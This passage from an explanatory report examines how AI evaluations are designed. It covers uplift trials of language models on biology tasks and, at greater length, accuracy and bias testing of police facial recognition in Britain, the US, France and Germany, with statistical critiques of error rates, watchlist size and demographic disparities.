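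Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a different approach to the problem of user skill. Five biologists with PhDs, two of whom specialised in plant disease, each worked with an expert in language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and one of the other teams beat a specialist team on every measure.

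Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. That may be right, but all five teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model helped them do so. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it, but nobody tested that. Five teams are also too few to establish that specialists and generalists perform equally well.

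These trials are quick enough to fit into a release schedule, which an eight-week trial often isn't. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. In its outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run larger human trials and commission independent assessments. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill.

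### Rich description or large numbers

Romero-Severson and colleagues think researchers should stop trying to prove statistically that AI helps, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success in a laboratory is too hard to measure. They would rather researchers record what people do at each stage, including the number and kinds of mistakes they make, and treat these observations as a main result. They argue that regulators and designers want to understand how AI changes people's behaviour, so nobody needs a single yes or no.

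Their own pilot somewhat supports this. It could not measure the size of the effect, but during the preparations the researchers noticed that ChatGPT's video and speech version kept mentioning red buttons that did not exist. This gave them an idea for a safeguard that a success rate alone would not have suggested: a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

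They also propose a different way to choose the number of participants. Researchers would estimate the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure, then divide one by that chance to get the minimum number of people with AI. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up each time will make about 100 attempts on average, so help that works only once in 100 attempts could be enough for them to succeed, and the trial would need at least 100 people with AI. This is a sensible way to connect a trial's size to a threat, but 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing something that happens 1% of the time. A 95% chance would require about 300.

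The argument about variation between people is less convincing, because random assignment is designed to handle it. If participants differ a lot, researchers need more of them, or several measurements at different stages, but the comparison is still fair. Participants' own impressions can't replace a control group. During Active Site's trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it was helping.

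Developers need a yes-or-no answer because they have to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Anthropic uses uplift trials as part of that decision, but a detailed account of volunteers' confusion could support either releasing the model or withholding it.

The two sides partly agree, despite their argument about significance. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better, other things being equal. But they estimate that designing, approving, running and interpreting a trial takes weeks to months, which is too long to repeat for every new model. They want groups of institutions to run one or more large studies, find out exactly where AI helps, and build benchmarks that test those points and are easy to repeat.

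Active Site surveyed participants, logged their prompts and searches, and tracked their progress step by step. Hong and colleagues know from these records that the models were recommending the wrong materials. Participants spent about 23,000 hours in the laboratory, but the trial still didn't clearly answer its main question. A trial of the same length with 350 people in each group would take more than 100,000 hours.

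Shorter tasks would be cheaper, and tasks that about half of the control group can complete would give more precise comparisons. Active Site makes this point about its own trial, but acknowledges that success at one task is a less direct measure of whether someone could make a virus. With ten participants, researchers can do little more than describe what happened, and they should say so instead of reporting success rates such as 60% against 20%. With a few hundred, they can also compare success rates, provided they choose tasks that a reasonable number of people can finish.

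## Testing facial recognition on people whose identity is known

It is easier to test facial recognition than to test how much a model helps with biology, because each face has one correct identity. Researchers can recruit people, photograph them and log each time they walk past a camera. They can then count how often the software recognises someone correctly, misses them or mistakes them for someone else. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, has done this for two systems that British police use on the street.

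### From camera to alert

In live facial recognition, a camera films a crowd, and software finds each face in the video and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Before the operation, police load a watchlist of face images to search for, and the software makes templates from those too. It compares every passing face with every image on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If the best score is above the match threshold, the system raises an alert. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person, a step that Kent Police calls adjudication.

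In retrospective facial recognition, police compare a picture from, say, a doorbell camera with a database of people they have arrested. The software returns the closest matches for a trained officer to review.

Testers measure two rates. The true positive identification rate, or detection rate, is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that produce an alert for the right person. The false positive identification rate, or false alert rate, is the share of passes by people not on the watchlist that produce an alert. The share of alerts that are correct depends on both rates and on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist.

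A longer watchlist gives each stranger more chances to resemble someone on it. If each comparison has a probability q of producing a false match, independently of the others, the false alert rate with N images is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ Nq

The approximation works while Nq is small. If q is one in 100 million, a watchlist of 1,800 images gives a false alert for about one passer-by in 56,000, and a watchlist of 18,000 images gives one for about one in 5,600. The detection rate hardly changes as the watchlist grows, because a wanted person's own image gets the same score whatever else is on the list. The system would name the wrong person only if someone else's image scored higher.

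### Technology, scenario and operational evaluations

ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, distinguishes three types of evaluation.

| Type | What testers do | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Run the software on stored pictures or video | Leaves out the people who operate the system |
| Scenario | Run the whole system on recruited people in an imitation of the intended setting | The setting and behaviour are staged |
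| Operational | Run the whole system in real use, on the people it is meant for | Testers seldom know who everyone was |

NPL classes its tests as technology evaluations because it replayed stored video. But the video came from real police operations, so the crowds were more realistic than in most tests of this type.

### How the laboratory ran its test

The most recent results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which covers the software that Essex Police uses. The evaluation used footage from July and August 2022, when 401 people walked past police cameras on three days in Oxford Street, one in Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Most of them came from agencies that supply actors and extras. The youngest were volunteers from the Police Cadets, a youth organisation.

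Staff took a custody-style photograph of each person, then gave them a badge with a barcode. Each person walked past the cameras about ten times, and staff scanned the badge every time. This produced 3,988 passes among an estimated 132,000 members of the public.

The volunteers were not on the watchlists that police were using on those days. NPL later replayed the footage against two watchlists of its own. One contained the volunteers, so every pass by a volunteer should have produced an alert. The other left them out, so any alert for a volunteer was false. NPL ignored alerts for members of the public because nobody knew who those people were.

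Both watchlists also contained about 180,000 police custody photographs as filler, with about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men). Essex Police's watchlists average about 2,000 images, but a list that short would probably have produced no false alerts in the whole test. NPL used a much longer list to get enough errors to count, then scaled the rate down.

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, had used the same footage to test NEC's NeoFace software for NPL. Some volunteers might already have been in the police's files, in which case the software would be right to match them. So he checked six suspiciously good matches and removed four people from the filler set.

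### Results for Corsight and NEC

The table shows NPL's results for Corsight at different match thresholds. The last column assumes a watchlist of 18,000 images.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alerts in the test | Estimated false alert rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
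| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

Essex Police uses a threshold of 55. With 1,800 images, the estimate at that threshold falls to 1 in 57,000. British police guidance suggests that the rate should usually be below 1 in 1,000.

NPL calculated the rate of 1 in 5,700 by counting seven false alerts, from three people, and dividing the observed rate by ten. By NPL's own figure for the uncertainty, the true rate could be as high as roughly 1 in 2,300, which would still meet the guidance.

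The scaling matters when police choose a threshold. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports advice from the Police Chief Scientific Adviser that lowering the threshold to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but might not justify a 0.23% increase in false alarms. An increase that large is possible only with the 180,000-image watchlist. With 2,000 images, the increase would be about one extra false alert for every 39,000 passers-by, which makes the lower threshold look much better.

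NEC's software had a detection rate of 89% and, with a watchlist of 10,000 images, one false alert in 6,000. These results look almost identical to Corsight's, but with 18,000 images NEC's false alert rate would be about 1 in 3,300. On the full watchlists, NEC's software produced 12 false alerts from seven people and Corsight's produced 7 from three people, so chance could easily explain the difference.

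Mansfield raised NEC's detection rate from 85% to 89% by relaxing the settings that decide which faces the software tries to match. False alerts rose from 10 to 12. He made the change after seeing the first results and measured its effect on the same footage, so the change might help less on another street.

A threshold set for one company's software does not apply to another's. An earlier Essex assessment promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" so that the software would treat groups equally. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the NEC test.

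### What "equitable" meant

NPL called the Corsight software equitable at a given setting unless a difference between groups was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. NPL counted a difference in false alerts as large enough only if the rate for the worst-affected group was above 1 in 1,000.

At a threshold of 50, that group was Black women. With a watchlist of 18,000 images, their estimated rate was about 1 in 375, so NPL judged the software not equitable. With a watchlist of 1,800 images, their rate was about 1 in 3,700, and NPL judged the software equitable. At a threshold of 55, NPL judged the software equitable with either watchlist because the differences weren't significant.

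The rates for each group imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts, and that a Black man and an Asian man set off one each. The estimated rate for Black women is about 1 in 1,200 with 18,000 images, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 400. NPL recorded too few errors to tell whether the software treats groups equally at 55.

This rule also makes the software more likely to pass a smaller trial. It would be safer to require the upper end of every group's confidence interval to be below 1 in 1,000. Corsight's software would fail at 55 with 18,000 images but would probably pass with 1,800, since the upper end for Black women would be about 1 in 4,000.

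The results at lower thresholds suggest the gap is real. At a threshold of 50, the false alert rate on the full watchlist was 1.71% for Black volunteers, 0.20% for Asian volunteers and zero for white volunteers. Mansfield also found significantly more false alerts for Black people when he lowered NEC's threshold. Police can keep the number of people affected very small by using a high threshold and a short watchlist, but that doesn't remove the underlying difference.

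Detection rates varied less. Corsight's software recognised Black men on 94% of passes and white men on 86%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the difference may be due to the day, since more Black volunteers came on 28 July, when detection was best for everyone. NEC's software did worst with Black women, at 83% compared with 90% for everyone else, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

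The results for children have a similar problem. NEC's software detected 84% of passes by people under 21, a significantly lower share than for older people. But the cadets all came on the most crowded day, when the detection rate was 77% for volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% for taller ones. Taller people may have blocked the camera's view of shorter ones. Spreading the cadets' visits over several days would have made it easier to separate the effect of age from that of the crowd.

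### How the test differed from police use

Several features of the test probably made detection easier. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day, while police may have only an old picture of someone. All five days were bright and sunny. Staff told the volunteers to walk through the area the cameras covered and not to look down at their phones, but a wanted person could look down.

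A University of Cambridge trial suggests how much such conditions can matter. In February 2025, researchers had 188 actors walk past Essex Police's own camera vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update reports that at the same threshold of 55, the system correctly identified only 50.7% of people on the watchlist. The two tests used different cameras, streets and seasons, and perhaps different versions of the software, so it isn't clear what caused the gap. Essex Police says both studies showed that the software "performs at a high level", which overstates the Cambridge result. The Cambridge figure is more relevant to a force deciding whether to use these vans in Essex.

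The Cambridge researchers also found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. In *Equality impact assessment*, written for Essex Police, Jennings (2026) puts the difference between Black and white people at about 10 in every 100. Although these were correct matches, the difference would still make policing unequal, because a wanted white person would be more likely to walk past unnoticed.

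Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six false matches involved Black people, who made up a quarter of the sample. Jennings, however, says there was no disparity. If false matches were independent and equally likely for everyone in the sample, at least four of the six would involve Black people about 4% of the time. That is some evidence of bias, but six errors are too few to estimate its size.

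Essex Police stopped using the system in August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days, and kept it off while investigating the Cambridge results. The force has since resumed using it at the same threshold. Corsight says it has changed the software to reduce the disparity, so neither test necessarily describes the version now in use.

One of those August alerts exposed a gap in NPL's test. Officers stopped someone whose face had matched a photograph of a missing child with a score of 75.46. NPL had found no false alerts with scores above 61, even with 180,000 images. But its filler images were custody photographs, which normally show a face from the front, and the child's picture was a side view. A test with ordinary custody photographs can't show how often the software makes mistakes with pictures from families or old case files.

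In other ways the software has done better in use than NPL's figures predict. NPL's rate of about 1 in 51,000 for a 2,000-image watchlist implies about 50 false alerts among the 2.59 million faces Essex Police had scanned by February 2026, but the force recorded four. NPL's rate is based on three people, so it could be far too high. The police count may also be too low, because the same person can appear more than once among the faces scanned, and officers may not find out that an alert was wrong unless they speak to the person.

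NPL left officers out of its tests, so it measured false alerts and not wrongful stops. A careful officer can dismiss a bad match, but people are worse at this than they expect. White, Towler and colleagues, in *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, told a British parliamentary committee in 2021 that staff who used facial recognition software in their daily work got half of their decisions wrong. Those staff chose from lists of eight faces. An officer with a live alert compares only one pair, so the error rate may differ, and measuring it would require a test with real officers.

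### Bias in the Police National Database

The largest differences between groups came from a test of retrospective search. British police use Cognitec software to run about 25,000 searches a month on about 19 million custody pictures in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested this software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). When the right person was in the database, the software found them in more than 99% of searches.

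When the person wasn't there, the chance of a wrong match depended heavily on their race and sex. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, so a Black woman was more than 200 times as likely as a white person to be wrongly matched. These rates were for one of the software's more lenient settings.

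Mansfield had earlier judged NEC's retrospective search equitable because it ranked the right person first in every search, but that judgment covered only missed matches. The Cognitec results show why testers need to check for wrong matches too, since a detection rate above 99% leaves almost no room for differences between groups and does not measure wrong matches.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published the findings in December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances" and that trained staff check every match. The ministry asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, while the police reissued their training and guidance. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that NPL found settings at which the replacement showed no significant differences between groups.

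Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of the bias only a week earlier. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO calls this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Some police had known for more than a year. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces successfully lobbied to reverse a measure that had reduced the bias, because the measure produced fewer potential suspects.

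The inspectorate reported in 2026. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* acknowledges that police have taken steps against bias but calls for more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch reads the report as confirming that police still use the biased algorithm. The inspectors' findings also weaken the Home Office's argument that human checks prevent harm. Investigators didn't always look for other evidence before acting on a match, and about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identity, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. (It doesn't.)

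### The test on members of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, tested Rekognition, a service that Amazon sold to police and other customers. The test cost $12.33 and compared photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, or about 5%, to people in the arrest photographs. Companies sometimes object that informal tests like this one overstate their software's errors.

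Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, which was suitable for recognising everyday objects, and that Amazon recommended 99% for police work. The company said it had run a similar test at 99% with more than 850,000 faces and found no false matches. The ACLU answered that a police force could easily leave the default setting unchanged.

Amazon was right that the 5% applies only to one threshold and one database. With 2,500 arrest photographs instead of 25,000, the ACLU would have expected about three false matches. But the default setting is reasonable to test if customers are likely to use it. The ACLU could have avoided much of the argument by reporting results at several thresholds, as NPL does. It still couldn't have shown how many correct matches a 99% threshold would lose, because the test wasn't designed to include people the software should have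 found.

Amazon's objection also didn't explain why people of colour were misidentified disproportionately often. They made up about 20% of Congress but 11 of the 28 false matches. If every member had been equally likely to be falsely matched, the chance of 11 or more being people of colour would have been only about 1.5%. A higher threshold would reduce the number of false matches but wouldn't necessarily spread them more evenly across racial groups.

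### Gender Shades and the American benchmark

Much of the concern about bias goes back to *Gender Shades*, a study that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published earlier in 2018. They tested how accurately three commercial systems classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are, but people often cite the study as evidence about facial recognition, as Jennings does for Essex Police.

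The study did help start research on recognition itself. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits it with prompting NIST, the US standards institute, to test for demographic differences. In December 2019, NIST published results for 189 algorithms. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, though some of the best algorithms for searching databases showed no detectable difference. NIST still tests new algorithms as companies submit them, so the 2019 results are a poor guide to any product on sale now. A buyer needs results for the exact version it will use. The Police National Database was still using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, and the company says later versions are much less biased.

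NIST's results can mislead buyers when a supplier selects and interprets them. Corsight gave Essex Police false match rates of 0.05% for white women and 0.11% for Black women, which it attributed to NIST. The rate for Black women was more than twice as high, though Jennings presents the gap as only 6 in 10,000.

Those rates are for comparing one pair of faces, at a far more lenient threshold than police use on the street. With a false match rate of 0.1% per pair and a watchlist of 1,800 images, about five in six passers-by would set off a false alert. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how the system would perform in Essex. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* also reports that NIST held no information to support them. NIST publishes its test data, so Essex Police could have checked before buying the system.

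## Police street trials of facial recognition and what they could not measure

European police tried live facial recognition in public places years before the laboratory tests of Corsight's and Cognitec's software. Yeung and Li compare four sets of these trials, two with volunteers in Nice and Berlin and two mainly on real suspects in London and South Wales.

| Trials | Stated purpose | Whom police searched for | Claimed or reported result |
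| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nice, three days in 2019 | Usefulness for citizens' safety and well-being | Volunteers, eight of them for identity checks | "Success" |
| Berlin, 2017–2018 | Benefits for policing at railway stations | 312 volunteers, then 201 | 80% accuracy |
| London, ten trials, 2016–2019 | When it is a "viable and effective policing tactic" | Watchlists of 42 to 2,401 people | Nine arrests and an "effective policing tool" |
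| South Wales, 69 trials, 2017–2020 | "Overall utility" | Wanted people and many others | No measured effect on crime prevention |

Yeung and Li found that the police forces had not said in advance how they would measure success or what result would count as success.

### The volunteer trials in Nice and Berlin

The Nice trial took place at one entrance to the city's carnival, where visitors passed through gates for bag checks. A company in Monaco lent the software for free. The eight volunteers included two hard cases, one who wore a disguise and another who supplied a 40-year-old photograph, but testing one person in a disguise reveals very little about how the software handles disguises in general. Even if the software recognised all eight volunteers, it could still fail for up to 31% of people like them. It would probably do worse in an open street, where people don't file past the cameras.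 The city nevertheless called the trial a success in its report, and plans followed for tests of six months to a year in real police operations across France.

Berlin's trial was much larger and better designed. The federal police and the national railway ran it at Südkreuz station for almost a year, with software from three suppliers. Each volunteer carried a transmitter that recorded when they passed the cameras. The testers could compare these records with the alerts and count every miss without stopping any passengers. Volunteers got a €25 gift card, and a few who passed most often got an Apple Watch. The prize encouraged repeat passes, which add less information than passes by new people.

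Germany's interior ministry announced an accuracy of 80%. Yeung and Li, citing the researcher Eireiner, say the success rate ranged from 12% to 65.8%. A combined figure can be higher than any single system's. If two systems each independently find 60% of people, counting a person as found when either one succeeds gives 84%. But this also combines the false alerts of both systems, and a station would have to run both. The ministry had not defined "efficiency", so there was no agreed standard for judging either figure. In January 2020 it decided not to install facial recognition for the time being and to put up more ordinary cameras instead.

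### The operational trials in London and South Wales

The Metropolitan Police tested NEC's NeoFace software in ten trials, at events such as the Notting Hill Carnival and in busy shopping areas. Two academics from the University of Essex watched the last six, from the control rooms and on the street. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes briefings in Stratford at which officers heard the trial justified as a way of catching wanted people, deterring crime, disrupting it and moving it elsewhere. With so many aims and no criterion for judging them, almost any result could look like success, because many arrests would suggest that the system detects criminals and few would suggest that it deters them.

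The Stratford cameras were at the Westfield shopping centre, although police intelligence indicated a high concentration of offences some distance away. Senior officers linked much of the crime that concerned them to homeless people, who rarely went into the centre. A trial there was unlikely to provide good evidence about whether facial recognition could reduce that crime.

South Wales Police used the same software at football matches, concerts, royal visits and a peaceful protest against the arms trade. The force said it wanted to learn how this affected crime prevention, but evaluators from Cardiff University could not determine what effect it had, if any. They learned more from an additional, controlled trial of image quality. The force had been putting poor pictures from social media on its watchlists, which made the system work less well, and it adjusted the watchlists after that trial.

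### Why trials on real suspects cannot count missed matches

To calculate a detection rate, police need to know how many wanted people the system found and how many it missed. In a trial on real suspects, they know only the first number, because a wanted person who passes without an alert leaves no record and police have no other way to count the wanted people in a crowd.

Officers confirmed eight correct matches in the six London trials that Fussey and Murray watched. Assuming the system found nobody else, it found 80% of the wanted people who walked past if there were ten of them, and 10% if there were 80. The trials can't distinguish between these rates because the number of wanted people who walked past is unknown, and running more trials in the same way wouldn't reveal it.

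The Met put a few volunteers into each crowd for its technical evaluation so testers could count how often the system missed them. This was a sensible addition, but the result applies to wanted people only if the police have equally good photographs of them and they behave near a camera as the volunteers did.

### Two error rates from the same trials

In July 2019 newspapers reported that the Met's system had been wrong 81% of the time in the London trials, while the Met gave an error rate of 0.1% for the same trials. Verdict, a technology news site, explained that 81% was the share of alerts that were wrong, while the Met had divided the wrong alerts by all the faces scanned.

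The 81% is the share of alerts that did not lead to a confirmed match, 34 out of 42. The system raised 46 alerts in the six trials, but Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street teams were in place and one repeat alert for the same person. Officers in the control room or on the street rejected 16 of the remaining 42 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight were the right person and 14 were not.

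| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed matches ÷ alerts | 8 of 42 (19%) | What share of alerts did police confirm as correct? |
| Confirmed matches ÷ completed stops | 8 of 22 (36%) | What share of the people stopped were the right ones? |
| Rejected alerts ÷ alerts | 16 of 42 (38%) | How often did officers disbelieve the software? |
| Wrong alerts ÷ faces scanned | About 0.1% | How likely is a passer-by to set off a wrong alert? |

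The 81% is the share of alerts that police did not confirm, and some of those may have been correct. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected or of the four who disappeared. If all 20 of those alerts were correct, 14 of the 42 were wrong, so the true share of wrong alerts lies between 33% and 81%. It is probably near the top of that range, since officers will have rejected many alerts because the two faces obviously differed. Fussey and Murray said only that eight matches were "verifiably correct", but The Register's *Metropolitan Police's facial recognition tech not only crap* (2019) left out "verifiably" and reported eight correct matches out of 42.

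There were also only 22 completed stops. If they were a random sample of such stops, the 95% interval for the share of correct stops would run from about 20% to 57%.

The Met's 0.1% is plausible too. All ten trials produced 150 alerts, of which police confirmed ten, so at most 140 were wrong. The Met counted about 180,000 faces, which gives an error rate of just under 0.1%. (Yeung and Li put the number of faces at about 18,260. That would make the rate about 0.8%, so they have probably lost a digit.)

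According to Big Brother Watch, cameras at Oxford Circus scanned 8,600 faces on one day in February 2020, and the system raised seven false alerts and one genuine one. The error rate was 0.08% per face scanned and 88% per alert. The per-face rate is relevant to a shopper deciding whether to worry about walking past. An officer who has just received an alert needs the per-alert rate, which measures how likely the system is to have flagged the wrong person. If a police force publishes only the per-face rate, it gives its officers too much confidence in each alert. Campaigners who publish only the per-alert rate make it sound common for passers-by to be wrongly flagged.

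The choice of denominator matters less now, because the Met's recent error rates look good both per alert and per face scanned. Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* gives 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests for the year to September 2025. The Met counted ten people wrongly flagged in that time, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. That is about 0.5% of alerts, and about one in 300,000 of the more than three million faces scanned. But more than half the alerts led to no arrest. Many of these may still have been correct, for instance if officers were checking that a sex offender was obeying court conditions. The error count is only as accurate as the officers' checks, and it leaves out everyone the system missed.

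### Why guessed ethnicity cannot show whether the software is biased

To compare false alert rates between ethnic groups, testers need to know how many people in each group walked past and how many of them set off a false alert. Berlin's testers could have asked their volunteers for their ethnicity. The police in London guessed the ethnicity of people who had set off alerts and used those guesses to assess whether the system was biased.

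Guessing the ethnicity only of people who trigger alerts doesn't give a false alert rate for each group, because nobody knows the ethnic mix of the crowd. Officers could estimate that mix by guessing everyone's ethnicity from video, but their mistakes would make the groups' rates look closer than they are. Suppose 1,000 Black people and 9,000 white people walk past, and the false alert rate is 1% for the first group and 0.1% for the second. If officers misjudge one person in ten from each group, the group they record as Black will contain 900 Black people and 900 white people. Its false alert rate will be 0.55%, against 0.11% for the group they record as white, so a tenfold difference will look about fivefold.

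A large enough disparity can still be worth investigating. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025) reports that 80% of the people the Met wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, or eight out of ten people. Chance alone would produce eight or more about 5% of the time if the crowds had been half Black, and about once in 2,400 such years if they had been a quarter Black. Chance is therefore a poor explanation unless the Met mostly put its cameras in areas where a very large share of residents are Black.

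But the software may not be the only cause. Fussey and Murray cite American tests in which false matches were more likely between people of the same demographic group. A watchlist with a high proportion of Black people would therefore produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, even with software that treats all groups equally. To separate the two causes, testers need a watchlist with a known demographic makeup, such as the one NPL built with equal numbers from six groups.

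In 2026 Essex Police said that its own data on alerts, stops and arrests showed no disparity between groups. It also said that it does not normally collect data on the demographic make-up of its watchlists. Without that data, and without knowing the demographics of the people who walked past the cameras, the force can't tell whether fair software would have produced the same numbers.

### Why changing watchlists prevented comparison

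The Met varied the size of the watchlist from trial to trial to find out how size affected results. Fussey and Murray give the figures.

| Trial | People on watchlist | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notting Hill Carnival, 2016 | 266 | 1 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, 2017 | 528 | 96 |
| Remembrance Sunday, 2017 | 42 | 7 |
| Port of Hull, June 2018 | 144 | 0 |
| Stratford, June 2018 | 489 | 5 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 306 | 1 |
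| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 |

Some of the Met's planners argued that a longer watchlist would produce more matches. The NPL's 2020 evaluation of the trials partly supported this, attributing most of the arrests to the longer lists. The claim is reasonable in principle, because a longer list gives the system more people to find, but the table can't establish it. The shortest list produced seven alerts, while a list more than three times as long produced none. In Soho, the same list produced five alerts one day and nine the next.

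The Met switched to a better algorithm partway through the series of trials and to better cameras before Romford. It also tightened the criteria for its watchlists between Stratford and Soho. The crowds and the hours of operation varied too. If arrests rose in the last few trials, any of these changes could be responsible.

A fair comparison would change one thing at a time. Testers could run two watchlists on the same video, as the NPL later did, so that the crowd, light and software were the same. The Met could also have alternated long and short lists on different days at the same place, but it would have needed many more days than it had.

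### The case for the trials and the case against

The NPL's 2020 report, which the Met commissioned, concluded that live facial recognition would help the police stop dangerous offenders and make London safer. It said the trials compared favourably with manhunts in their use of resources. Duncan Ball, a senior Met officer, told The Register that the trials had succeeded in identifying wanted offenders and that the public would expect police to try new methods.

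Ball's claim about identifying offenders is true but modest, since the police made nine arrests over the ten trials. The comparison with manhunts is weak, as Yeung and Li argue, because a manhunt is a search for one very dangerous person, while the watchlists included people wanted for a wide range of reasons. The NPL also left out the cost of the equipment. The Register reported that the trials had cost more than £200,000 by January 2019, before the two in Romford. That is at least £22,000 per arrest. Nobody measured what the same money would have achieved in ordinary police work, so we can't tell whether the trials were good value.

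The trials also used far more officers than a normal patrol would. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, told Fussey and Murray that police could never routinely station 20 officers around a van. If a trial needs that many people to catch the suspects the system identifies, its arrest rate is a poor guide to the arrest rate in everyday use.

A better argument for operational trials is that some problems appear only when real officers use the system. The Met's evaluators said that their April 2019 trial, which used only volunteers, offered limited lessons for policing. Fussey and Murray's evidence supports this view. In 14 of the 22 stops they observed, officers had judged the alert credible but found that they had stopped the wrong person. In the last Romford trial, officers on the street received alerts on handheld devices. They often went ahead with a stop after the control room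 had decided against it, but never called off a stop that the control room had ordered. A test of the software alone would have missed this tendency to intervene. The Met also learned where to station its officers and fixed technical problems with the handheld devices.

The London trials were useful as pilots, but they could not show that the technology makes the city safer. The Met also ran them in the wrong order. Yeung and Li propose a sequence adapted from drug testing, in which testers start in the laboratory, move on to volunteers in the field and only then try the system in real operations. The Met held its volunteer trial after all ten operational ones. In 2018 the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory body, similarly said that the Met could have measured false positives and false negatives in a simulation, and would have had a better case for testing on the public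 once it had exhausted that option.

The Met adopted facial recognition permanently in January 2020. Yeung and Li say its announcement did not mention the trials' findings. They worry that such tests become "show trials", which get the public used to a technology the police have already decided to use. The Met's motives are hard to establish, but a criterion published in 2016 would have made this suspicion easier to dismiss.

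### Consent, arrests and the courts

Researchers normally get people's consent before experimenting on them. Police in London and South Wales couldn't ask everyone in a crowd, so they relied on their general powers to prevent crime. London's Metropolitan Police put up signs and handed out leaflets. At the first few trials, passers-by had no way to avoid the cameras. At later trials, avoiding the cameras required anything from crossing the street to an 18-minute detour.

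Combining research with police work also meant that people who declined to take part by turning away from the cameras could look guilty. Officers at Stratford were briefed that avoiding the cameras was not suspicious in itself, but some still treated it as suspicious. In Romford, police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he covered his face.

Errors in the system or the records harmed other people. Five plain-clothes officers stopped a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street before they found that the alert was false. Some people were on the watchlist for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers arrested them for lesser ones instead. Fussey and Murray called these operations "test deployments" instead of trials, because the Met tested the system during live police work, which influenced the tests. They concluded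 that a court might well find the deployments unlawful.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reached that conclusion about South Wales. Edward Bridges, a privacy campaigner, had brought the case with support from the civil liberties group Liberty. The court found three faults:

- The force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- Its data protection assessment wrongly assumed that scanning people's faces did not interfere with their right to privacy.
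- It had accepted the supplier's assurance that the training data were diverse, without evidence, and so had not met its legal duty to consider discrimination.

The third finding matters most for testers because the force broke the law by failing to find out whether the software was biased, and the court didn't need proof that it was. The judgment did not ban the technology, and lawyers still disagree about the ruling's scope. In April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Met's current use does not breach human rights or privacy law, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom police had detained after a false alert in 2024, was one of the claimants in that case.

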